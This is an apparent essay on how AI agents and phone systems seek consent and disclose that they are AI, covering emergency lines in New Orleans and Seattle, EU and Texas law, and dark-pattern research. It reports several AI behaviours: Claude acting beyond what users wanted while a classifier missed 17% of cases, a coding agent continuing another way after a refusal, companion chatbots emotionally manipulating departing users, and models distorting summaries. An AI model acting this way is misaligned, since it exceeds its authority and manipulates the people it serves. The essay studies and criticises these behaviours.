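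The agent must then avoid treating the permission as broader than it is. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a user who says "get us home tonight" has not said anything about the free seats.

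The agent also should not treat a series of approvals as standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a stable preference. If the traveller has accepted ten paid upgrades while boarding, the agent has learned something about p but still has no authority to buy the eleventh.

Permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 16 of 21 systems let users set an agent's scope in advance, and describes a drift in which that scope only expands. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced used it in over 40%. Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had switched from approving actions to supervising the agent, which a traveller in a security queue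 can't do.

An expiry date limits this growth even if nobody remembers to withdraw a permission. This is particularly useful because withdrawal often works badly. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those six did so only between sessions. Michael and Roesner also found no way to withdraw access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it if the user returned to them.

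Consent is even harder to revoke when one agent enlists another. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the second agent may pass personal data to other companies and then carry on as if the person still consented. They also warn that the same authorisation may count for more or less on another day. If the traveller has since mentioned that her father feels too ill to fly, the agent should ask again even though the permission hasn't expired.

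### Refusal and silence

It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. If the traveller says no to the $900 tickets, she may be rejecting the price, the flight, or any more travel that day. The agent may keep looking, since searching commits her to nothing, but it should not buy a cheaper pair or keep asking about small variations. It can tell her once that it will keep the morning seats unless she asks for something else.

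Silence is even harder to interpret. The traveller's phone may be in a tray at the security scanner, or she may have seen the message and be thinking about it. When a LookOut user did not respond, the program withdrew its question and left the calendar alone. It waited longer if the user was likely to want help, or if it detected a sound such as "hmm". It was sensible to give a hesitant user more time, and the program never treated a lack of response as agreement.

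Some agents might instead say, "I'll buy these in two minutes unless you stop me." This makes buying the default, so the person with the least time has to act to prevent it. It also limits how high r can be. If the traveller sees only half of these messages in time, she can stop at most half of the purchases she doesn't want, however carefully she reads the messages she does see.

When time is running out, the agent should try another channel, such as a phone call, and renew the hold if the airline allows it. If she still doesn't answer, it should let the hold lapse and keep the free seats. This is a real loss for her, since she probably wanted to fly tonight. To avoid it, the agent can ask a follow-up question at booking. If she says "ask me first", it can reply, "What should I do if I can't reach you?" If she says to buy the tickets anyway, the agent can buy them without a further reply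 because she has already made that choice.

When an AI can't get an answer, the right fallback depends on what the person stands to lose. In an unattended Claude Code session, repeated blocks by the classifier end the process because there is no user to consult. If a patient doesn't answer a question about using an AI note-taker, the doctor should take notes by hand. On an emergency line, hanging up could be disastrous, since a silent caller may be hurt or hiding. A caller who says nothing to the New Orleans AI should at least return to the queue for a human, as happens when a caller says no.

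## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

A New Orleans caller who says no to the AI goes back to the queue for a human, but she may never learn that an AI answered her. AI disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that one is listening to or assisting in the exchange. Disclosure involves no request, so it can't replace consent. But without it, a caller may believe a human has understood her and accept an answer she would have questioned from software.

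Disclosure is hardest on an emergency line, where callers are frightened and any added sentence delays the rest of the call. New Orleans and Seattle have both used AI on their emergency lines for about three years without telling callers during the call. The New Orleans AI speaks to callers, while Seattle's listens to them talk to a human dispatcher.

### New Orleans

The New Orleans AI asks people whether they are calling about a known crash, and lets those who say yes hang up if they have nothing to add. OPCD's account of the script doesn't include the AI telling callers that it is an AI. Neither does the version that Karl Fasold, the agency's director, gave in a radio interview, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprinted newspaper report, confirms that the line doesn't explicitly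 tell callers they are talking to an AI, but describes the voice as obviously not human.

The agency has good reason to keep these calls short. Fasold estimates that each crash brings in 20 or more calls, and that the AI saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day at an agency about 40% short of full staffing. The AI also has little power over callers. According to Fox News, it can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and it hands callers back to a human if it can't understand them. OPCD reviewed every call the system handled in its first three months and reported no errors.

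Disclosure would use little of the time saved. Carbyne, which makes the system, says it triaged more than 3,500 events in 90 days, or about 39 a day. If each event was one call, adding "I'm an AI, not a person" would take a total of about a minute and a half of callers' time a day and no operator time.

The most serious risk is that a caller says yes by mistake and hangs up, because the call then doesn't count as abandoned and nobody calls back. During the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, when a man drove a truck into a crowd, an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human. GovTech reports that the incident was classed as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. It is unclear why the AI took those calls, since OPCD says the AI answers only calls made near a crash that somebody has already reported.

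Someone who has just seen a truck hit a crowd could truthfully say yes when asked if she is reporting an accident. If she knew that software was asking in order to sort duplicate reports, she would have more reason to explain that she was reporting a different incident.

Reports disagree about how long the system has been running. Tyler's original newspaper story, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), described a tool that the agency was still testing. The corrected version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), reported that it had been running for two years, as did Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, reported three years.

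In June 2023 the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) announced that the system would launch in the last quarter of that year, and it now says live use began that autumn. The system had therefore been running for almost three years when the story spread in August 2026. The agency does test other uses of the AI, but not on the live 911 system.

### Seattle

In Seattle, people who call 911 about a medical problem speak to a human dispatcher from the fire department. Software from Corti, a Danish company, analyses the call live. If it classifies the call as suitable for a nurse line for minor problems, it shows the dispatcher a message, and the dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that these messages began in December 2023. The department had not told callers about the software, and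 its website had no notice about it.

Transferred callers reach a nurse line, a call centre in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, where the usual standards for fast ambulance response don't apply. They may wait hours for an ambulance, and the city doesn't track the waits. In 2022 a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours after a transfer and died without receiving care. Her death came before the live prompts began, but it shows the harm a wrong transfer can do.

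The prompts seem to have changed what dispatchers do. Corti's publicity credited them with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. The department's medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would transfer calls at more similar rates, but Beekman reports that this didn't happen. Neither figure measures whether the extra transfers were right, and the department had no data on whether callers were better or worse off.

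In September 2026 the fire chief told the city council that dispatchers still make the decision, but acknowledged a gap in oversight, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). He said that the prompts respond to a caller's words, pace and tone, as EMS1 reported, and officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. (In the EU, inferring a caller's emotions from her tone would trigger a separate duty to tell her.)

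Long before this, in 2019, one of the city's technology officers warned the fire department in a memo that AI on medical calls could worsen bias, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), her recommendations apparently led to almost nothing. The memo listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports, and experts have since called for the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

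The department's main defence is that a trained human makes every decision. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and callers don't usually hear about the other tools a dispatcher uses. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. He added that callers can't avoid the AI because they have no other number to ring.

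That lack of choice removes one common reason for disclosure, which is to let people go elsewhere. But a caller who knows that software has classed her problem as minor can still correct the classification, perhaps by mentioning that she is also short of breath.

### How much a human in charge protects the caller

Blomberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Copenhagen to test how dispatchers respond to such prompts (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). They used an earlier Corti system that monitored calls for signs that someone's heart had stopped. It flagged 5,242 calls in 2018 and 2019. Dispatchers saw an alert for a randomly chosen half of these and handled the other half without one.

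Doctors later confirmed a cardiac arrest in 654 of the calls, about one in eight. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw alerts and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alerts therefore didn't clearly improve recognition, even though earlier Danish research had found that the software detected cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers did, but with more false alarms.

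Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial had little reason to trust an alert that was usually wrong, and they already recognised most cardiac arrests. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems. It still shows that a prompt may not help people even when the software behind it performs well alone.

The Copenhagen alerts also pushed dispatchers towards sending more help, so a false alarm might waste an ambulance, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle could delay one. Transfers in Seattle rose after the prompts began. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the prompts caused the rise, but a caller can't assume that her dispatcher will overrule a wrong prompt. Disclosure therefore matters more in Seattle, where the AI's advice can leave a caller with less help.

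### Non-emergency lines

AI has spread faster on lines for less urgent calls. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). New Orleans is preparing an AI for its 311 line, where about half the calls are requests for information. GovTech reported that the agency didn't plan to announce when the AI goes live.

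Fasold told Axios that an AI mistake on the non-emergency side is "an inconvenience", whereas on 911 someone could die. This is a good reason to try AI on 311 first, but it also leaves little excuse for not telling callers about the AI, since someone asking about rubbish collection can spare two seconds to hear that an AI has answered.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear and to be given no later than the first interaction. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If New Orleans were in the EU, the duty would probably fall on Carbyne rather than the emergency line.

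The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on these duties explain what counts as disclosure. On the phone, the system should say explicitly at the start that it is an AI, for example with "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. Each new person has their own first interaction, so if a caller hands the phone to a neighbour, the AI should tell the neighbour too. It must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

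Article 50(1) has an exception for when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The New Orleans system's artificial voice would be a weak defence, because the guidelines don't let providers rely on this exception when the system is open to the public, including children and elderly people, who may find its nature less obvious. A second exception covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but not if the public can use them to report crimes. The guidelines give AI-powered police hotlines as an example. Article 50(1) also has no exception for emergencies, so an emergency line that takes reports of crime would normally have to tell callers that they are dealing with an AI.

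The New Orleans tool would probably count as AI under the Act, because it interprets speech in several languages and OPCD trained it on recordings of local calls. There is some doubt, because the agency says that the tool isn't a large language model, and the guidelines exclude simple automated replies that follow fixed rules.

The guidelines expect more disclosure from an AI agent, which should say both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. When the traveller's agent rings the airline, it should say that it is an AI calling on her behalf. If the airline's agent contacts her about the cancelled flight, it should say that it acts for the airline. That helps her judge its advice, because the airline may owe her a seat that its agent is offering to sell. Her own agent should also identify itself to her at key steps, including when it asks her to authorise a purchase.

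Article 50(1) doesn't cover tools that only assist a human. The guidelines give the example of customer service staff who use AI to help them communicate, and Seattle's prompts to dispatchers seem similar. A provider isn't exempt just because a human could step in, but in Seattle a human conducts the call.

Another provision, Article 26(11), would probably cover a European version of Seattle's system. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. The Act lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls as high-risk. The duties for these systems don't start until December 2027, so for now neither article would require a European city to tell callers about a system like Seattle's, although data protection law would still apply.

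### What Texas law requires

Texas has a stricter rule for public bodies. Section 552.051 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a government agency that offers an AI system intended to interact with consumers to tell each consumer that they are interacting with an AI, before or at the time of the interaction. The agency must do so even if this would be obvious to a reasonable person, so it could not skip the disclosure on the grounds that the system's voice sounds artificial.

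The section allows delayed disclosure in an emergency, but only in a separate subsection about health care. When someone uses AI in relation to a health care service or treatment, the provider must disclose it no later than the day the service begins. In an emergency, the provider may instead disclose it as soon as reasonably possible.

This delay probably doesn't cover a government call line. The section defines health care services as those provided by an individual licensed, registered or certified to provide them, which doesn't describe software that asks about a car crash. The delay is more likely to cover a line that passes callers to licensed nurses, at least for the nurses' part of the call. On a plain reading, a Texas city that copied the New Orleans system would have to disclose the AI by the start of each conversation.

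The rule has gaps. The act that created it defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, so the rule may not cover visitors or people calling on behalf of an employer. An emergency line can't sort callers that way before it answers, so it would have to tell everyone. The rule also lets an agency disclose through a link to a web page, which is useless to someone on the phone. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and must first give the agency 60 days to correct a violation.

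Texas law requires more disclosure about AI note-takers than Article 50(1) does. The EU guidelines list transcription tools among the systems that don't interact directly with people. The Texas subsection on health care covers any AI used in relation to treatment, so a hospital would have to tell an emergency patient about the note-taker. It could wait until the emergency had eased, but even if the law allows that delay, a doctor who wants the patient's consent to a recording has to mention it first.

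### How people react when they know

Organisations that prefer not to disclose often worry that people will hang up or stop cooperating. The best-known evidence comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from a voice bot or a human. When the bots didn't disclose that they were bots, they sold as much as skilled staff. Disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Hang-ups didn't explain the drop. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring.

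Disclosure had a similar effect on cooperation in another early experiment. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Bots posing as humans were better than real humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot.

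Both studies came before modern chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest. In the sales experiment, customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to disclosure. More than a billion people now use AI, so the effect may well be smaller today.

Newer experiments find milder resistance. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from an AI, and were less willing to follow it. They reacted the same way when they thought a doctor had used AI, so a dispatcher who mentions being prompted by an AI may also lose some trust.

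In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they knew a message came from an AI. Telling a frightened caller that she is talking to an AI could therefore make her feel less heard, although getting an ambulance quickly matters more to her.

None of these experiments involved a real emergency call. People reading about an imaginary patient have time to dislike AI, whereas someone whose father has collapsed may follow any sensible instruction. Fasold says that most New Orleans callers thank the AI and hang up, but his remark isn't a measurement, and the system hadn't told them it was an AI.

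If far fewer people buy once they know that a bot is calling, that is a reason to tell them, because it shows that the information matters to their decision. Consent to a sale that depends on hiding it is weak. In an emergency, disclosure could do harm if it made someone hesitate over a correct instruction. A booking agent should therefore say that it is an AI without waiting to see how the sale goes, but an AI giving life-saving instructions has a stronger case for a short delay.

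### When to say it

Disclosure is usually best in the first sentence. It takes two or three seconds, meets the EU and Texas deadlines, and lets people decide how to speak to the system before they start. Someone who knows she is talking to an AI can give short answers, check that it has understood the address, or ask for a person.

Suppose instead that an AI has to coach a caller through chest compressions because no human is free. (The New Orleans system doesn't do this.) The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is commonly estimated to fall by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without resuscitation. A 2.4-second disclosure would therefore lower it by at most about 0.4 points, but if 15 seconds of argument followed, that could lower it by up to 2.5 more. The disclosure itself does little harm, so the case for delaying it depends mainly on how many callers would hesitate, which nobody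 can infer from sales calls.

A reasonable compromise is for the AI to give one urgent instruction, such as "Push hard on his chest", and then say that it is an AI in the same turn, before the caller has to reply. This probably meets the disclosure deadlines in the EU and Texas, since she is told as the interaction begins. Waiting until the end of the call would not meet them, and it could leave her feeling deceived at a terrible moment and less willing to trust the line next time.

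An AI should disclose that it is an AI before it asks for a decision or for information. Only an instruction that protects someone from immediate physical harm should come before the disclosure. This exception should stay narrow because a deployer might describe almost any sentence as urgent, including one that urges a traveller to buy quickly.

Public notice in advance takes no time during the call, and it lets residents object before the system affects them. It is especially useful in Seattle, where the AI listens to every medical call and adding a sentence to each one would delay many people whom the prompts never affect. But notice alone would not satisfy the EU rule for an AI that talks to callers, and many callers would not see it. New Orleans had over 18 million visitors a year, according to the city's 2023 announcement of its system, and few of them would have read a local notice.

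New Orleans also shows that one announcement isn't enough to inform residents. The agency presented its system at an industry conference in 2023, but three years later a misleading headline led worried people to contact the mayor's office and the city council. The agency then published a clear explanation of when the AI answers and how to reach a human. The false story might have spread less easily if residents had seen that explanation earlier and heard a short disclosure on each call.

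A sensible arrangement for Seattle would combine a prominent public notice with a sentence from the dispatcher whenever a prompt from the AI contributes to a transfer. Callers would then learn about the AI when it is about to affect their care and they can still object. The extra sentence would mainly delay callers whose problems seem minor. The fire department says it will be open about AI from now on and is putting a planned note-taking tool for firefighters through the city's full review process.

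### Possible wordings

The wordings below are invented. The times assume a speaking pace of 150 words a minute and count "911" as three words.

| Situation | Wording | Whole message | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| An AI answers a call near a known crash | "New Orleans 911. I'm an AI, not a person. Are you calling about the crash at Canal and Rampart?" | 8.4 s | 2.4 s |
| An AI answers a caller in a burning building | "Get out of the building now. I'm an AI, not a person." | 4.8 s | 2.4 s |
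| A dispatcher transfers a caller after a prompt | "An AI flagged this call for the nurse line. I've checked, and I agree." | 5.6 s | 3.6 s |
| A traveller's agent rings an airline | "I'm an AI agent calling for Ana Silva. Are two seats left tonight?" | 5.2 s | 3.2 s |

"I'm an AI, not a person" is blunt, but a frightened caller is unlikely to misunderstand it. "Virtual assistant" is vaguer, and some people may take it to mean a human who works remotely. A name such as AVA doesn't help, because it could belong to a person. "Powered by advanced language technology" describes the software without telling the caller that no human is on the line.

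The dispatcher should say "I've checked" only if it is true. If dispatchers accept most prompts without thinking, "I've checked" falsely reassures callers about their only safeguard. The agent's wording leaves out the name of the company that runs it. The airline may need that name if something goes wrong, but the agent can send it in writing.

An AI that has disclosed what it is can still mislead people by sounding too human afterwards. If it says "I've seen a lot of crashes like this" or "I'm sending my team", a caller who missed the disclosure may think she has reached an experienced operator. If she then asks, "Are you a real person?", the AI should say no before it says anything else.

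## Wording a short request without steering the answer

After telling someone that it is an AI, a system may have about ten seconds left to make a request. What it leaves out can decide the answer, so it should name the action and the one consequence most likely to change the person's mind. It should also explain how to refuse and what will happen if the person says nothing.

The traveller's agent could ask, "Should I buy two non-refundable seats home tonight for $900? That gives up tomorrow's free seats. If you say no or don't answer, I'll keep those." The question takes about ten seconds to say. The agent can send the landing time, baggage rules and seat numbers to her phone.

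### Choosing the one consequence

A consequence is worth mentioning if the person probably doesn't know about it and might answer differently if they did. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 70% chance the traveller doesn't realise she would lose the morning seats, and a 20% chance that learning this would change her answer. Mentioning it would then change her answer 14% of the time. If there is a 50% chance she doesn't know that the flight lands after the last train, and a 10% chance that this would matter to her, the figure for the train is only 5%. The agent should mention the seats. (A risk of serious harm deserves a place even if it rarely changes anyone's answer.)

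An agent that earns commission might say "You'd be in your own bed by one". This is true and could well change the person's answer, but only towards yes. If the request has room for only one consequence, it should usually be the best reason to refuse, because the person can already see from the offer why they might accept.

A short request can leave out consequences that will follow whatever the person answers. *Stakeholder Views on Novel Consent Forms for an Acute Stroke Trial* (Speight, Adeoye and colleagues, 2025) quotes an investigator who described fights with an ethics board that wanted five more pages about matters such as the risk of a CT scan that every patient was having anyway.

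### Consent in eight seconds

In 2021 Amazon began letting users of its voice assistant, Alexa, give apps access to personal data by speaking. If the user doesn't reply within eight seconds, Alexa asks again. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) argues that this process undermines informed consent. The paper draws on law and earlier research and does not test how people answer.

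In Amazon's sample conversation, a user asks an app called Ride Hailer for a lift. Alexa asks for permission to share the user's name, location and mobile number, and says the user can answer "I approve" or "no". The user learns the price of the ride, fifteen dollars, only after approving. By then, refusing would mean starting again with another app, and Seymour and colleagues think many people will agree so that they don't have to.

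They also object that the request doesn't identify the app's developer and that users can't withdraw consent by voice. Because the app and Alexa's own system sound identical, an app could imitate the official request without the user noticing. They suggest removing the time limit, requiring developers to explain why they want the data, and letting people withdraw consent by voice.

Alexa gives users eight seconds to answer, which is long enough to say no, but it treats silence as a failure to answer, so the user has to speak to make the question go away. If the request says that silence means no, the system doesn't need to ask again. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, a later study with experts by Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), recommends asking for fewer decisions and treating permissions differently depending on whether the user can opt out. For example, a ride service needs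 a pick-up point but may not need the user's full name.

### Forms that patients helped to design

Doctors' consent forms often run to twenty or thirty pages. *Partnering With Patients to Bridge Gaps in Consent for Acute Care*, by Dickert, Bernard and colleagues, describes forms that researchers wrote with patients and relatives for heart attack and stroke trials. According to Dickert's slides, *Partnering with Patients to Make Consent More Meaningful*, the new forms have about three pages of content, begin with the important facts, and follow the order of a conversation. One heading is "How is this different from what will be done normally?"

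The nine patient advisers also wanted honesty about the reasons for a study and its possible benefits. They thought generic warnings did not protect patients, and standard legal wording could make patients trust the researchers less. A separate sheet holds further information for later.

Dickert, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *Getting the Most out of Consent*, report that every site in a large stroke trial approved such a form with few changes. Staff interviewed by Speight and colleagues liked its length and layout. One coordinator explained most of the study aloud before opening the form, then used the form to cover the rest. For those patients, the spoken summary was the main request, so its wording mattered at least as much as the form's.

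The evidence that these forms help patients is thin. PCORI, the US institute that funded the project, notes that the final interviews did not reflect experience of the new process and that the study included only English speakers. Dickert says researchers still need to learn whether the forms affect trust, respect or enrolment. The project is a good guide to what patients want from a request, but it hasn't shown that they understand the shorter forms better.

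### Who asks, and what they leave out

A request may also seem less valid because an AI makes it. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people in the UK to judge the consent of Robin, a fictional patient about to have a diseased gallbladder removed. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation, but the researchers attributed it to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT.

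| Who sought consent | People in group | Strongly agreed it was valid | Would not be satisfied in Robin's place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surgeon | 124 | 86% | 1% |
| Junior doctor | 131 | 89% | not compared here |
| Consent-GPT | 121 | 63% | 36% |

Another 25% of the Consent-GPT group somewhat agreed that the consent was valid, so most people accepted it. But in the story, Robin had two weeks to use the app and ten minutes with either doctor on the morning of the operation. People rated the AI lower even though it gave Robin more time. The survey didn't test a hurried request from the app, which people might judge more harshly.

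Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital over a complication. In the Consent-GPT group, the median rating was 20 if the app had mentioned the complication and 81 if it hadn't. With the surgeon, the medians were 10 and 75. Leaving out the risk affected the ratings far more than who had asked for consent. A ten-second request leaves out nearly everything, which is a strong reason to send the details in writing soon afterwards.

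### Rewriting a request to an emergency patient

Suppose a doctor wants to use an AI note-taker with a patient who has chest pain, and says:

"We use a brilliant AI here so I can focus on you instead of typing. Nearly everyone's happy with it, and we need to get going, so you don't mind if I switch it on, do you?"

A better version is:

"Can an AI record us and draft my notes, to save me typing? A software company would store the recording. The AI stays off unless you say yes, and your care will be the same either way."

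The second version takes about fourteen seconds, slightly less than the first. It makes clear that the AI will record the conversation, whereas "switch it on" is vague. It keeps the doctor's reason for asking, as the patient advisers would want, but drops "brilliant" and describes the benefit as the doctor's own.

The fact most likely to change the patient's answer is that the recording will be stored, particularly if they are about to mention drugs, as XY was. If the company deletes recordings at once, the doctor should mention a different fact. The request no longer says "Nearly everyone's happy with it" because that gives the patient no information about the recording and makes refusing seem odd. XY's medical assistant applied the same pressure.

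"We need to get going" is true of the treatment but not of the recording, which the doctor could start later or not at all. "You don't mind, do you?" invites agreement and makes short answers ambiguous, since "no" could mean "no, I don't mind" or "no, don't record me". With the new question, yes and no have clear meanings.

The last sentence covers both refusal and silence, and it removes the fear of worse care. The doctor must make sure the sentence is true, including for a patient whose notes will now take longer. Anyone else in the room also needs to agree, since "us" includes them.

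### How screens change people's answers

A dark pattern is a design or phrasing that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make. Most early experiments on dark patterns used websites. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 American adults a paid plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. Participants learned only afterwards that the offer was fake.

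The control group could simply accept or decline. The second group saw a mild dark pattern, with buttons labelled "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To refuse, they had to choose "Other options" and then state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The third group saw an aggressive version, in which people who tried to refuse also had to go through several screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could continue.

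In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gives acceptance rates of 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild design and 42% with the aggressive one. Counting everyone who abandoned the experiment without answering as a refusal lowers the aggressive design's rate to 37%. If the control group's answers show how many people wanted the plan, the mild design led about one in six of those who didn't want it to accept, and the aggressive design about one in three.

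The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one caused no such backlash, so a company can't rely on complaints to reveal a mild design. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild design.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual tactics for getting people to accept a data protection plan. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were especially effective. Messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance, but participants had little reason to think the plan would run out. False urgency may work much better on a stranded traveller, who knows that seats are limited.

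*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied the pop-ups that ask permission to track people online. A browser extension showed eight pop-up designs to 40 people in the United States as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Whether the pop-up blocked the website made no difference to the consent rate.

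People rarely looked for hidden options, and 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page. When participants submitted detailed preferences, they left the defaults, which were set to refuse, unchanged in 103 of 124 cases. Nouwens and colleagues also cite an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected. These results show that an unchanged default is weak evidence of what someone wants.

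Among 680 popular UK websites, half had no "reject all" button and 56% had optional boxes already ticked. Only 11.8% met three basic legal conditions: people had to take an action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

If an AI asks for consent aloud by saying "You can say yes or hear more options", it leaves refusal out of the first sentence, like a consent form that puts it on the second page. It can also preselect an answer by saying "I'll go ahead, then, unless there's a problem", or shame the person by asking "So you'd rather leave your father in the terminal overnight?"

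Designers can make yes and no equally easy to choose, and pick facts for their importance to the person answering. Any influence that remains is easier to defend than leaving out the button for saying no. Some designers might still object that steering is unavoidable because no wording is neutral, and the cookie experiment gives them some support. Putting detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points, and it isn't obvious which rate reflects what people really wanted.

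### Conversational systems that resist a no

A chatbot can steer people more than a web page can, because it can respond when they refuse. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, reply when someone says goodbye. A language model held 1,200 short conversations across six apps and ended each one by saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

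The replies included accusations that users were leaving too soon, hints about something users would miss, and claims of being hurt. Some ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either said goodbye politely or gave one of five manipulative replies.

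| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 s |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 s |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 s |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 s |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 s |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 s |

The chatbot reply that was most effective at keeping people in the conversation was also the mildest: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People stayed because they were curious, and in other groups anger led them to send more messages. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In 75% of the conversations that continued, people said again that they wanted to leave. In 43%, they replied politely, sometimes even after the chatbot had described grabbing their arm.

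Some of this difference is unsurprising, because most of the other replies invite an answer, unlike a polite goodbye. Staying to chat is also much less serious than agreeing to a purchase. Still, politeness could keep a traveller listening after she has refused the tickets. If her agent replies "Okay, but before you decide, there's one thing you should know", it reopens a question she has settled, with a fact that should have been in the request if it was important enough to mention.

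Repeated asking can wear people down even without an emotional appeal. Suppose someone who doesn't want the tickets has a 90% chance of refusing each time, independent of earlier answers. The chance of refusing three times in a row is only 73%, and in practice tiredness could lower it further. One participant in Dickert's research recalled that when he told a researcher to go away, the researcher replied that if he signed the form, "I won't bother you anymore". An AI should ask again only if the person didn't hear or something important has changed, such as the price.

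*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 language models for a wider set of dark patterns, using 660 prompts. Three of those models judged all the replies and found dark patterns in 48% of the 9,240 conversations, with rates for individual models from 30% to 61%. The judges may have favoured models from their own families. On bias towards a company's own products, for example, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' replies as less deceptive than the other two judges did. The prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, so the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are now far out of date.

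The *DarkBench* category most relevant to consent is "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the conversations that tested for it. An agent does the same kind of task when it reduces a page of fare rules to one sentence. If it turns "non-refundable except for a $400 fee" into "refundable", the traveller's yes isn't valid consent, however politely the agent asked. *DarkBench* doesn't test false urgency, shaming or nagging, so a good score would not show that a model asks for consent fairly.

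Language models can also improve consent. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues about coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a doctor, and were about as satisfied. But the skill that helps a model explain something to a particular person can also help it persuade them.

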